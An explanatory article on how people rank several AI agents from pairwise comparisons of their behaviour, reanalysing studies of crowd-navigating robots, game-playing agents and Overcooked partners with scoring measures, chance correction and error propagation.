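# Ranking several AI agents from pairwise comparisons of their behaviour

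## What does it mean to rank AI agents from pairs of behaviours?

Ranking AI agents from pairwise comparisons means putting three or more AI systems in order from best to worst after watching them two at a time. People need the whole order, not just the winner, when the winner may be unavailable. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Blair, who is shopping for a self-driving car. The car that drives best may cost too much or arrive late, and Blair then has to settle for the second or third best. A software developer has the same problem when the leading model is too expensive to run. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) also allows for evaluators who care mainly about the top three agents.

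### Agents, clips and the true order

In this literature, an agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions to reach a goal, such as a robot crossing a crowded space or a program playing a board game. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. In practice the two words often refer to the same thing. In *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023) asked people to rank three robots that were in fact one simulated robot at three stages of its training, so only the policy differed. Robotics papers commonly refer to ranking "policies" because the hardware stays the same while the policy changes.

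Most people judge a policy by its behaviour, because they cannot judge it from the numbers inside a neural network. They usually see that behaviour in a behaviour clip, a short recording of one or more agents acting, which papers often call a behaviour summary. The clips in *From Actions to Words* (2025), a user study with three agents, ran for about 20 seconds each. Du and colleagues put two robots in each clip, both heading for the same goal.

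A pairwise judgement is a person's decision about which of two agents is better. Some systems also accept ties, so they need a rule for counting them. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two browser games that coding agents built for the same task and vote for the better one; a tie counts as half a win for each side. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paid crowdworkers to compare videos of simulated robots, and recorded ties but left them out when computing the ranking. A complete ranking orders all the agents from best to worst, with one agent in each place, so it cannot contain ties.

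To test how well people rank agents, an experimenter compares their rankings with a true order, which is set by a stated measure of performance that the judges do not see. Du and colleagues used mean reward, the average number of points a robot earned per run, which was 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5 for their three robots. Dodge and colleagues used a tournament in which six agents played a four-in-a-row game on a nine-by-four board. Every pair played 1,000 games, for a total of 15,000. The best agent won 4,470 of its 5,000 games and the worst won 503. The participants had two hours each and watched at most 34 games.

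The researchers are interested in human judges for situations where large-scale performance data, such as the results of these 15,000 games, are expensive or do not exist yet. In their experiment, they used the tournament only to mark participants' answers, and they kept bulk statistics out of the interface because those would have given the answer away.

The word "true" is also a slight overstatement, because a different measure can produce a different order. Dodge and colleagues played each of their six agents 1,000 times against an opponent that moved at random. The agent in fifth place in the tournament won 81.4% of those games and the agent in fourth place won 73.0%, so this measure would have swapped the two.

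Sometimes people also produce the reference ranking that the votes are checked against. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 612 pairwise votes on seven robot policies at seven universities. After each vote, the evaluator ran the other five policies on the same task, and gave all seven a progress score from 0 to 100. The average scores over these 4,284 runs served as the true order. This reference is very thorough, but it is less independent of the judges than a reward function or a tournament, because the same evaluators cast the votes and gave the scores.

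### Counting pairs and orders

As the number of agents *n* grows, the number of possible orders grows much faster than the number of pairs. Pairing each agent with the *n* − 1 others counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The agents can be ordered in *n*! ways, since any of the *n* can come first, any of the remaining *n* − 1 second, and so on.

| Agents | Pairs | Possible orders | Chance level, one pair | Chance level, complete ranking |
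|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 50% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 50% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 50% | 0.83% |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 50% | 0.14% |

Raw accuracy on pairs and raw accuracy on rankings do not belong on one scale. The more obvious reason is that they have different chance levels, meaning the accuracy that pure guessing would reach. Suppose a group of people gets 60% of its pairwise judgements right, and also 60% of its rankings of three agents. Guessing would get half the pairs right but only one in six of the rankings, so the group does slightly better than chance on pairs and 3.6 times as well as chance on rankings. A common correction is to subtract the chance level from the accuracy and divide by the difference between perfect accuracy and chance, which turns the two figures into 0.20 and 0.52.

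Even after the correction, pair and ranking tasks still differ, because a complete ranking is correct only if every pair in it is correct. If the true order of four agents is A, B, C, D, someone who ranks them A, B, D, C has five of the six pairs right, or 83%, but the ranking is wrong. Accuracy would therefore drop somewhat from a task on pairs to a task on rankings even if people handled each pair equally well, so a drop alone is not evidence that ranking confuses people.

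Ranking several agents is harder than comparing two, but it can give experimenters more information. Dodge and colleagues describe a pairwise judgement as a one-bit measurement: it has two possible answers and guessing is right half the time, so a researcher needs a large sample to learn much. Six agents can be ordered in 720 ways, so a ranking of them carries about 9.5 bits. Marking the ranking only as right or wrong discards most of that information.

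### Four ways to score a ranking

Suppose the true order of four agents, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, and a judge ranks them D, B, C, A. The judge has placed B and C correctly but swapped the best agent with the worst.

Exact match gives credit only for a perfect ranking, so this one gets none. Du and colleagues scored their three-robot rankings in this way.

Counting the agents in the right place gives 2, for B and C. Dodge and colleagues call this count the pigeonhole score.

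Rank loss is the total number of places by which the agents are misplaced. If agent *i* belongs in place *i* and the judge puts it in place π(*i*), the loss is Σ|*i* − π(*i*)|, which statisticians call Spearman's footrule. *The exact Spearman rho-footrule region via optimal transport* (2026) gives the same formula. The judge put A three places too low and D three places too high, so the loss is 6. The loss is always even, because the total number of places that some agents move up equals the total that others move down.

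The last measure, which Lanctot and colleagues use, is the Kendall tau distance, or the number of pairs in the wrong order. The judge ranks D above A, B and C, and ranks B and C above A, so every pair except B and C is in the wrong order, which is five out of six. Hadjicostas and Monico (2015) report the same two values, a loss of 6 and five wrong pairs, for this arrangement of four items.

Another judge makes a different mistake and ranks the agents B, A, D, C, swapping the top two with each other and the bottom two with each other.

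| Measure | D, B, C, A | B, A, D, C | Average under pure guessing | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong | right 1 time in 24 | wrong |
| Agents in the right place | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rank loss | 6 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Which judge did better depends on the measure. The ranking D, B, C, A beats guessing on the number of agents in the right place, while B, A, D, C gets the worst possible score. But B, A, D, C is the better ranking on both rank loss and wrong pairs, and of the 24 possible orders only the full reversal has more wrong pairs than D, B, C, A. The second verdict seems more sensible for Blair, because a buyer who trusted B, A, D, C would get the second-best car and one who trusted D, B, C, A would get the worst.

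Rank loss and the number of wrong pairs usually rise and fall together. *A re-examination of the Diaconis-Graham inequality on the symmetric group* restates a theorem that the loss is at least the number of wrong pairs and at most twice that number. The two measures differ in emphasis. According to *Asymptotic representations for Spearman's footrule correlation coefficient* (2025), rank loss captures the size of the shifts in rank, while counting pairs captures the consistency of the order.

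Wrong pairs and rank loss also need different benchmarks. A guesser gets half of the pairs wrong on average. Diaconis and Graham showed that a guesser's average rank loss for *n* agents is (*n*² − 1)/3, a result restated in the doctoral thesis *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs*. The largest possible loss is *n*²/2, rounded down, so a guesser averages 5 out of 8 for four agents and about 11.7 out of 18 for six. *A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity* (2018) works through every order of ten items and finds an average of 0.50 of the maximum for wrong pairs and 0.66 for rank loss. A ranking with half of the maximum rank loss is therefore somewhat better than a guess, though it is easy to mistake for chance.

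None of these measures treats a mistake at the top as worse than the same mistake at the bottom, but Blair would. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also compute the share of the true top *k* agents that are missing from the judged top *k*. With *k* = 2, the ranking D, B, C, A has an error of one half because A is missing from its top two, while B, A, D, C has an error of zero.

### Who combines the pairs

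Pairwise judgements do not by themselves guarantee a ranking. If each pair among three agents is judged once, with no ties, there are eight possible results. Six fit an order, and the other two are cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Someone or something has to turn the results into one order, and there are two quite different ways to do this.

In mental combination, one person sees several pairs and then writes down an order without using a formula. Du and colleagues showed each participant three clips, one for every pair of robots, and asked for a ranking from best to worst. Dodge and colleagues let their ten participants choose which agents played each other, then had them rank all six. People ranking this way may forget a clip or let one striking failure decide the ranking, but they can also consider how convincingly an agent won.

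In statistical combination, many people judge pairs of agents, and nobody has to rank the whole set. Someone who votes on A and B need not have seen C. A statistical model, most often the Bradley–Terry model, uses all the votes to estimate a strength score for each agent, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. Jangir and colleagues ranked six robot policies this way from more than 8,500 preferences. *RoboColosseum* (2026) describes a plan to do the same for trials on physical robots, and cites the precedent of Chatbot Arena, where people compare language models without knowing which is which. Sorted scores always form an order, so the final list doesn't show whether the votes contained a cycle.

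The two arrangements also yield different kinds of evidence. With mental combination, every participant produces a ranking, so Du and colleagues could calculate the share of rankings that were exactly right and compare it with the 1/6 expected by chance. Atreya and colleagues had 612 votes but only one ranking for each statistical method they tried. A share of correct rankings would have been meaningless, so they reported how closely each ranking correlated with the true order.

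## How accurate are people at ordering three robots, compared with judging two?

Du and colleagues asked people to pick the better of two robots and to rank three. When the clips showed scenarios chosen to bring out differences between the robots, participants got 95% of the pairs and 65% of the rankings right. With randomly drawn scenarios, they got 54% and 30% right. Du and colleagues conclude that people are less accurate when ranking with both kinds of clip. This is right for the chosen scenarios, but the results for the random ones don't support it, because a guessed ranking is less likely to be correct than a guessed pair.

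### The robots and the survey

All three robots used DS-RNN, a neural network that steers a robot through a crowd, but each ran a version from a different stage of training. The best robot earned more than twice the mean reward of the worst, and the middle robot's mean reward was slightly closer to the best robot's.

Du and colleagues recruited 40 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $4 each. In part one, participants watched six clips, each showing two robots. After each clip, they chose the better robot, briefly gave a reason and rated how hard the choice had been. In part two, they watched three clips, one for each pair of three robots, then ranked the robots and explained the ranking. The robots were identified only by number so that their names could not hint at the answer.

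Some of the clips, which the paper calls N-first trajectories, show scenarios drawn at random. The others came from adaptive search, an algorithm that looks for scenarios in which two robots behave as differently as possible. Du and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether adaptive search helps people spot the better robot. The comparison between judging pairs and ranking was a by-product, which may explain some of the gaps in the design.

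### Results

The counts and accuracies below are the paper's. The 95% intervals (by Wilson's method) and the last column are arithmetic on those counts.

| Task | Clips | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval | Chance level | Distance covered from guessing to perfection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | Random | 65 of 120 | 54.2% | 45–63% | 50% | 8% |
| One pair | Adaptive search | 114 of 120 | 95.0% | 90–98% | 50% | 90% |
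| Ranking of three | Random | 12 of 40 | 30.0% | 18–45% | 16.7% | 16% |
| Ranking of three | Adaptive search | 26 of 40 | 65.0% | 50–78% | 16.7% | 58% |

Adaptive search improved accuracy on both tasks and more than doubled the number of correct rankings. But the estimates for rankings are imprecise, because there were only 40 of each kind. The true accuracy of rankings with adaptive search could be anywhere from a half to more than three quarters, and estimating it to within five percentage points either way would take about 350 rankings. The intervals for pairs are probably a little too narrow, because the calculation treats the 120 judgements as independent even though each participant made several.

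### Is ranking the harder task?

With random clips, people were 24 percentage points less accurate at ordering three robots than at judging two. With adaptive search, they were 30 points less accurate. These drops alone don't show that people found ordering harder, because random guessing would also be 33 points less accurate, falling from 50% to 16.7%.

The correction for chance in the last column allows for this. If each participant either knows the answer or guesses blindly, the corrected figure is the share who know it. With adaptive search, 58% of participants would know the order of the robots, and one in six of the remaining 42% would guess it, which adds 7 points and gives the observed 65%. On pairs, 90% would know the answer. The drop from 90% to 58% is too large to be noise, since the intervals, corrected in the same way, run from 79% to 95% for pairs and from 39% to 73% for rankings.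 Some loss is inevitable because one wrong pair makes the whole order wrong. Whether mistakes on pairs can account for all 14 wrong rankings is a separate calculation.

With random clips, accuracy corrected for guessing was 8% on pairs and 16% on rankings. The intervals are wide and overlap (−9% to 26% for pairs, 2% to 35% for rankings), so these results don't show that ranking was easier, but they also give no sign that it was harder relative to guessing. Participants beat chance on the rankings, getting 12 of 40 right, which pure guessers would match or exceed only about 3% of the time (one-sided p ≈ 0.03). They did not clearly beat chance on the pairs, getting 65 of 120 right, which guessers would match or exceed about 21% of the time. The claim that accuracy suffers therefore holds for adaptive search, but with random clips participants were already too close to chance on pairs for accuracy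 to fall much.

People can know part of an order, so it is too simple to assume that they either know all of it or guess. A participant who knows which robot is worst but cannot separate the other two will get the full ranking right half the time. A group of such people would score about 50%, but the participants who saw random clips scored 30%. Either many of them could not pick out the worst robot, or the clips misled them about the other two. A random clip can easily mislead, because the robot with the higher mean reward may do worse in the one run that people see.

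Two features of the survey may also have improved the rankings. Participants had practice by part two because they had already watched six clips. They also saw each robot in two of the three clips, which gave them a second look at any robot whose first run was uninformative. In part one, they had only one clip for each pair.

### What the survey leaves unsettled

The paper is unclear about whether each participant saw both kinds of clip. Six clips for each of 40 people makes 240 pairwise judgements, which matches the two sets of 120. All 40 people may have seen three clips of each kind in part one and made one ranking with each kind in part two. Alternatively, 20 people may have seen only random clips and 20 only adaptive ones, with everyone making two rankings.

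The statistics depend on how many people saw random clips. If all 40 saw both kinds of clip, the 40 rankings with random clips come from 40 different people, and the comparison with guessing is valid. If only 20 people saw random clips, each person's two rankings may well have resembled each other. In the extreme case where each person got both rankings right or both wrong, the result would be equivalent to 6 right out of 20, and people who were guessing would do at least that well about 10% of the time.

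The advantage of adaptive search over random clips is better supported. If all 40 people saw both kinds of clip, a paired test gives a two-sided p-value of at most about 0.03, no matter how many people got both right. Under the 20-person design, with the same pessimistic assumption about repeated rankings, the p-value is about 0.06.

The number of clips is a less obvious problem. Each participant picked a random number from 1 to 4, which assigned them to a scenario, so the 40 people probably saw clips from the same small set. An unlucky draw of random clips could make the better robot look worse to everyone who saw it, and recruiting more people would only measure the effect of that draw more precisely. The intervals in the table account for chance differences between people but not between clips, so they understate the uncertainty about random clips.

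Du and colleagues also used different start and goal positions in the two parts, to keep the parts independent. As a result, people judged pairs on one set of clips and ranked on another. If the clips in part two happened to show the differences between the robots less clearly, accuracy would have fallen even if ranking were no harder than judging pairs. A cleaner test would show two groups the same clips, asking one group to judge each pair and the other to give the whole order.

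There are no results for individual pairs either. If each pair appeared equally often, an average of 54% could mean that participants were close to guessing on all three, or that they got 80% right when the worst robot was compared with the best and only about 41% on each of the other two pairs. The two cases would call for very different remedies. Similarly, scoring rankings by exact match treats all five wrong orders of three robots alike, although two swap a single adjacent pair and one is a complete reversal.

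Careless participants are a common worry with paid online samples, so Jangir and colleagues started their survey with ten pairs whose answers they knew and excluded anyone who got fewer than eight right. Someone choosing at random would pass about one time in 18. Carelessness seems less of a worry for Du and colleagues, because an inattentive crowd could not have got 95% of the pairs right with adaptive search. The poor results with random clips are therefore probably due to the clips rather than to inattention.

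It is unclear how far the results apply elsewhere, because the experiment covers one task, three agents and one small sample of people. The robots were also a single learner at different stages, so they may have differed mostly in skill. Rival products would often differ in style as well, or be much closer in quality. There is also no obvious way to estimate people's accuracy with five or six robots from their 65% accuracy with three.

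The study may also have had little outside scrutiny. Its senior author, Driggs-Campbell (2025), does not list it among journal articles or peer-reviewed conference papers. A doctoral dissertation, *Autonomous system safety* (Du, 2023), does cover this line of work. It presents comparing policies through contrasting clips as an offshoot of methods for finding failures in autonomous systems.

### Have later studies tested people on more agents?

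Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment or published a comparable accuracy figure for rankings between 2023 and 2026. People ranked four agents in at least two studies from this period, but the researchers wanted to know which agent people preferred, so they did not mark the rankings as right or wrong.

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people play Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare and deliver soups together. Each person played eight rounds with each of four AI partners, without knowing which was which, and then ranked the partners by how well they had cooperated. The partners were CooT, a model that adapts to a new player from recent rounds; BC, which imitates recorded play; and MEP and HSP, which had trained with varied populations of partners. HSP's training partners had hidden preferences.

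| Partner | Mean return (points per round) | Collaboration rating | Times ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 18 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 8 |
| BC | 51.0 | 2.0 | 5 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 5 |

Half of the participants ranked the partner with the highest mean return first, twice the rate expected from guessing. This is the closest figure to an accuracy rate for four agents, but it measures accuracy poorly. Participants were ranking how cooperation had felt, which can differ from how well they scored. For example, they rated HSP above BC for collaboration although they earned about ten points less with it. A given person may also have scored best with a partner that did worse on average. Return also depends on how well the human plays, not only on the agent.

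In their main text, Wang and colleagues report only which partners were ranked first. With all 36 complete rankings and the return each participant earned with each partner, one could calculate how often people ranked the four partners in order of return. Random guessing would get this order right 1 time in 24. The test would still be easier than the one with robots, because players can see how many soups they deliver.

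*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), which introduced HSP, describes a similar exercise with 60 volunteers in five groups, one for each kitchen layout. Each volunteer played freely with four partners and ranked them by how much they had helped. The researchers then broke the rankings into pairs and, for every two partners, subtracted the share of players who preferred one from the share who preferred the other. Du and colleagues did the reverse, showing participants pairs and asking them to produce an order.

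This study could not give an accuracy figure because its researchers treated human feedback as the fundamental measure, which left no separate true order to check the rankings against. They reasoned that a player with unusual preferences may choose a strategy that earns few points, so the score can understate how good a partner is. They recorded scores in another stage, where volunteers tried to earn as many points as possible, but did not use them to check the rankings.

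The two Overcooked studies also got different results for the partners they share. The 2023 volunteers preferred HSP to its rivals, including MEP, by a clear margin. In the later study, MEP had more first places, a higher collaboration rating and a higher return than HSP. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the later team used its own implementations and a single layout. They do show that people who rank HSP and MEP are ranking particular trained agents in a particular kitchen.

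In other recent studies, people judged several agents, but no individual gave a complete ranking. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played one episode with each of six AI methods and rated statements, such as whether they had enjoyed playing, on a five-point scale. Sorting those ratings would not give a complete ranking, because six agents rated on five points must include at least one tie on every statement. Participants also did not all play with the same six agents, since the software drew each agent from eight trained versions of its method.

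*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) trained six policies for a small grid world with coloured balls and lava. Participants gave feedback to an agent and then assessed updated policies, but did not put the six in order. *From Actions to Words* used three agents, and its participants compared summaries of the agents and matched summaries to videos.

In *CoArena* (2026), people only pick the better of two runs, and a statistical model computes the ranking from their choices. If the votes don't show which of two agents is better, the leaderboard gives each a range of ranks, such as 1 to 2 and 1 to 3. Du and colleagues did not give their participants this option. A participant who could tell only that one robot was clearly worst still had to rank the other two, and had an even chance of being marked wrong.

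## Do mistakes on single pairs explain the mistakes in the ranking?

Mistakes on single pairs explain only some of the mistakes in the ranking. In the experiment with three robots, people who saw clips from adaptive search misjudged 5% of the pairs. Errors at that rate can make at most 15% of rankings wrong, but 35% were wrong. Something else probably went wrong while people were ranking, but the experiment cannot distinguish between several possible causes.

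### How errors on pairs reach the order

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and a judge gets each pair right with probability *p*, independently of the other pairs. The three judgements can then turn out in eight ways. The last column uses *p* = 0.95, the accuracy that Du and colleagues found with adaptive search.

| Pairs judged wrongly | Resulting order | Probability | At *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
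| None | A, B, C | *p*³ | 85.7% |
| A–B | B, A, C | *p*²(1 − *p*) | 4.5% |
| B–C | A, C, B | *p*²(1 − *p*) | 4.5% |
| A–C | cycle | *p*²(1 − *p*) | 4.5% |
| A–B and A–C | B, C, A | *p*(1 − *p*)² | 0.2% |
| B–C and A–C | C, A, B | *p*(1 − *p*)² | 0.2% |
| A–B and B–C | cycle | *p*(1 − *p*)² | 0.2% |
| All three | C, B, A | (1 − *p*)³ | 0.01% |

The probabilities of the two cycles add up to *p*(1 − *p*), or 4.8%. The wrong but consistent orders make up the remaining 9.5%. A single mistake produces a cycle only when it is in the comparison between the best and worst robots. If it is between two neighbours, the resulting order is consistent, so the judge has no reason to suspect a mistake.

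Participants had to give an order, so anyone whose judgements formed a cycle had to reverse one of them. If they picked one at random, they had a one in three chance of recovering the correct order when the cycle came from a single mistake, and no chance when it came from two. Settling cycles this way adds only 1.5 percentage points, which brings the share of correct orders to about 87%. If participants always felt least sure of the mistaken judgement and reversed that one, the share could reach about 90%.

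On these assumptions, about 35 of the 40 rankings with adaptive search should have been right, but participants got 26 right. With random clips, where accuracy on pairs was 54%, the same calculation gives about 8 correct rankings out of 40. Participants got 12, and chance could easily produce that difference.

### A limit that holds however the errors are related

Independence is a doubtful assumption, because someone who misunderstands the task may well get all three pairs wrong. But a judge who gets all three right can only produce the true order, so a wrong ranking requires at least one error. If each pair has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error cannot exceed 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%, however the errors are related. It reaches 15% only if no judge makes more than one error, and it falls to 5% if the same judges get all three pairs wrong. The limit also holds if some pairs are harder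 than others, as long as the three error rates average 5%.

If the true rate of wrong rankings were 15%, the chance of seeing 14 or more among 40 independent rankings would be about 0.001. This calculation takes the 5% error rate on pairs as exact, but that rate is an estimate from 120 judgements. If the true rate were 10%, near the top of its 95% interval, errors that never fell on the same person could make 30% of rankings wrong, and 14 wrong out of 40 would not be surprising. A likelihood-ratio test that allows for uncertainty in both rates gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. This is still decent evidence that errors at the part-one rate do not fully explain the wrong rankings, but it is much weaker than a p-value of 0.001 would be.

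One can also calculate how many wrong rankings must have come from people who made no mistakes on pairs in part one. This number depends on which of the two possible designs the experiment used.

If all 40 people saw both kinds of clip, at most six people made the six wrong judgements, and each of them gave one ranking with adaptive search. They therefore gave at most 6 of the 14 wrong rankings, so at least 8 came from people who had judged all three pairs correctly.

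If 20 people saw each kind, again at most six people made a mistake on a pair, but each could have given two wrong rankings, for a total of 12. So at least two wrong rankings came from people who got all six pairs right.

Both counts are minimums. If two people had made all six mistakes, the counts would rise from 8 to 12 and from 2 to 10.

### What else could have spoiled the rankings?

Harder clips are the simplest explanation, since people ranked the robots on different clips from those they had judged in part one. The new clips would not have needed to be much harder, since the calculation above gives the observed 65% correct rankings if accuracy on each pair drops from 95% to 85%. One awkward clip could have the same effect. If 35% of people misjudged two neighbouring robots and everyone judged the other two pairs correctly, 35% of the rankings would be wrong. Adaptive search also looks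 for a separate scenario for each pair, so a robot's two clips may not be comparable.

Participants' own ratings fit this explanation but don't test it well. After ranking with adaptive search, about 70% agreed that their worst and middle robots were easy to tell apart, and about 80% agreed that their middle and best robots were. So between about 30% and 50% did not find both distinctions easy. But people can find a distinction easy and still get it wrong. With random clips, 80% said the worst and middle robots were easy to tell apart. If all of those people had placed the worst robot correctly and guessed the order of the other two, more rankings would have been right than actually were.

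Forgetting is another possible explanation, because people had to keep three clips in mind when ranking. Someone who forgets A–C can still work out the order from A–B and B–C. Someone who forgets either of the other two clips still knows which robot is best or which is worst, and has an even chance of guessing the order of the remaining pair. If everyone judged perfectly and then forgot one clip at random, two thirds of the rankings would still be right. Forgetting alone would therefore explain the result only if nearly everyone forgot one of three short clips they had just watched.

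Psychologists also disagree about how much memory matters when people combine comparisons. *Towards a resolution of some outstanding issues in transitive research* describes work on whether people who have learned how B compares with C, and C with D, can infer how B compares with D. Several researchers predicted how often people would succeed by multiplying how accurately they remembered each of the two learned comparisons. Others found that remembering the comparisons and making the inference were statistically independent. If the second view is right, someone could remember every clip and still get the order wrong.

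Participants may also have confused the robots' numbers. In part two, they had to follow three numbers across three clips, and swapping two numbers would have turned a correct order into a wrong one. About nine such mix-ups in 40 rankings would be enough. Dodge and colleagues made them less likely by giving each agent a colour and asking participants to fill in a form after every game, which also served as notes.

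People were so accurate on pairs that they were probably paying attention in part one, but they may have paid less attention later or taken less care with a ranking question. The political scientists Atsusaka and Kim asked 1,082 American adults to rank a household, a neighbourhood, a city or town, and a state from smallest to largest. Only 70% got it right. After allowing for lucky guesses, Atsusaka and Kim estimated that 32% had answered at random. One of the more common wrong answers was the exact reverse, so some people may have misread which end of the scale was which. That mistake is hard to make when choosing between two robots.

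A similar amount of random answering could explain the robot rankings. If 32% of participants ranked at random and the rest were right 87% of the time, about 65% of the rankings would be correct. The match is partly luck, since the two surveys differed in their participants and tasks, but it shows that participants need not have been unusually careless. This explanation is also consistent with the good results in part one. Atsusaka and Kim found a correlation of only 0.25 between passing one attention check and passing another, so people who are careful at one point in a survey may not be careful later. For the same reason, the quiz that Jangir and colleagues gave at the start cannot guarantee attention throughout. However, they also made people describe what each robot had done before choosing between them, which helps prevent lapses on each pair. Du and colleagues reported no attention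 check.

Finally, people may have judged every pair correctly but failed to combine the judgements into a ranking. Combining them should be easy with three robots, because the best one wins both of its comparisons and the worst one loses both. But *Active Iterative Social Inference in Multi-Trial Signaling Games* found that several people made errors in accumulating evidence when they had to work out an order of three items over several trials. Their task was probably harder, since they had to infer preferences from signals, while Du and colleagues showed every pair directly.

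Harder clips and inattention seem the most likely main causes, because a modest amount of either would produce the whole shortfall. Memory lapses and mixed-up numbers could easily have added to it.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A study could distinguish between the explanations by collecting pairwise answers and a ranking from the same people on the same clips, since each explanation predicts different results. Participants would choose the better robot after each clip, answer the same three questions again from memory after the last clip, and then rank the robots. They would also use the same format to rank something with a known answer, such as the four communities.

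| Explanation | Answers straight after each clip | Answers from memory | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder clips | Often wrong | Mostly unchanged | Fits the answers |
| Memory | Right | Some wrong | Fits the later answers |
| Mixed-up numbers | Right | Right with a still from the clip, wrong with numbers alone | Two robots swapped |
| Inattention while ranking | Right | Mostly right | Doesn't fit; known-answer ranking often wrong too |
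| Failure to combine | Right | Right | Doesn't fit; known-answer ranking right |

Answering questions about pairs may help people rank the agents, so a second group should watch the same clips and give only the ranking. If this group did worse, the difference would measure how much the questions helped.

Du and colleagues could answer part of the question without new participants. Their records should show whether the people who ranked wrongly were the same people who misjudged pairs in part one, and the participants' written explanations may show which robot they thought had won each clip.

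### What happens with more agents?

Errors on pairs become a much bigger problem as the number of agents grows. The table assumes that accuracy is 95% on every pair and that errors are independent.

| Agents | Pairs | All pairs right | All adjacent pairs right | Accuracy per pair needed to get all pairs right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 86% | 90% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 6 | 74% | 86% | 98.3% |
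| 5 | 10 | 60% | 81% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 15 | 46% | 77% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 45 | 10% | 63% | 99.8% |

With six agents, a judge who is right on 95% of pairs gets all 15 right less than half the time, but some mistakes can be corrected. If the judge wrongly puts the worst agent above the best, the results for the four agents in between will usually contradict that judgement, and a good method of combining the pairs can overrule it. A mistake on two adjacent agents swaps them in the ranking, because every other comparison fits the swapped order just as well as the true one. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*, note that with one comparison per pair, there is only "one noisy bit" to decide which of two neighbours is better. The fourth column is therefore an upper limit on how often any method can find the exact order under these assumptions.

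As the number of agents grows, it soon becomes infeasible to recover the exact order, but we can still get a good approximation. Braverman and Mossel proved that the order which contradicts the fewest judgements is very likely to have a rank loss roughly proportional to the number of agents. On average, then, each agent stays within a fixed number of places of its true position, however long the list gets. If the order were guessed at random, the average error per agent would grow with the length of the list. *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (2017) proves that no algorithm can make the expected loss grow more slowly than the number of items.

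These results assume that asking about a pair again does not help. In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025), errors are "persistent", meaning that the same comparison always gives the same answer. This reasonably describes a person who watches the same misleading clip twice.

### Why average accuracy on pairs misleads

The table also assumes that every pair is equally difficult, but pairs far apart in the order are usually easier. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes the same pattern in experiments on learned orders, where accuracy generally rises with the number of items between the two being compared. Average accuracy can therefore look high because most pairs are far apart, while the order depends on the few close pairs.

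The tournament that Dodge and colleagues ran shows how large the gap can be. Their six agents played 1,000 games per pair. Based on those results, someone who watched one game per pair and took the winner to be the better player would be right about 84% of the time on average. The figure is 92% for the ten pairs that are not adjacent in the ranking, but only 68% for the five that are. The third and fourth agents were almost even, at 526 wins to 474. The chance of getting all five adjacent pairs right is 14%, whereas applying the 84% average to each would give 42%.

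The interface in that study showed participants how each agent had scored its possible moves, as well as the winners. Two of the ten participants ranked all six agents correctly. The other eight made 31 placement errors in total, 23 of which were off by only one place. Seven participants placed the best agent correctly, and seven placed the worst correctly. The third and fourth agents were misplaced most often.

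A set of easy pairs can also make judges look better than they are. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people decided which of two captions fitted an image better. The majority chose the caption with the higher known rating every time, and two people agreed on 95% of the pairs on average. One reason, according to the paper, is that many of the captions differed greatly in quality. Such results are little evidence of how well the same people would order captions of similar quality.

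Whether more agents make the average more misleading depends on where the new agents fall. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Bradley–Terry model with equal gaps in strength between neighbours. Adding items extends the list at its ends, so most of the new pairs are far apart and easy. Cycles come almost entirely from close neighbours, so their share of all groups of three shrinks rapidly as the list grows.

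Pokharel and colleagues did not see this decline when three small language models compared households in need of housing or patients in an emergency department. The share of cycles stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew. Their method partly guarantees this, because they formed the smaller sets by drawing cases at random from the larger ones. A random subset has the same expected share of cycles as the full set, whatever errors the judge makes. It also covers the same range of quality with fewer cases, so adding cases back makes adjacent cases closer in quality instead of extending the range.

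Adding an AI agent that is much worse than the others creates easy pairs and raises average accuracy, but does little to help order the rest. If the new agent instead falls between two closely matched agents, it replaces one difficult adjacent pair with two that are likely to be harder still.

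## How do people turn what they saw of pairs into one order?

In laboratory studies, people who learn an order from pairs seem to keep a rough estimate of how good each item is and sort by it, instead of reasoning from one pair to the next. The closest study of how people do this with AI agents is by Dodge and colleagues, who had ten participants rank six game-playing agents. Most rankings were close to the true order. Participants reached them in very different ways, and those who watched more games generally ranked the agents more accurately.

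### The six agents and the task

All six agents came from one neural network, which Dodge and colleagues trained over 125,000 games against an opponent that moved at random. They then made damaged copies of the network, each by adding random noise to the weights in one layer. Six layers and four amounts of noise gave 24 copies, from which they chose five that were spread fairly evenly in skill. The undamaged network was the sixth agent and the best. They call the copies mutant agents, after mutation testing, in which programmers plant small bugs in software to see whether their tests catch them.

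This produces agents with a known order without training a new network. However, Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that noise may imitate random errors well but not the systematic errors of real products. Spotting an agent that plays slightly worse everywhere is a different task from spotting one that fails in a particular kind of situation.

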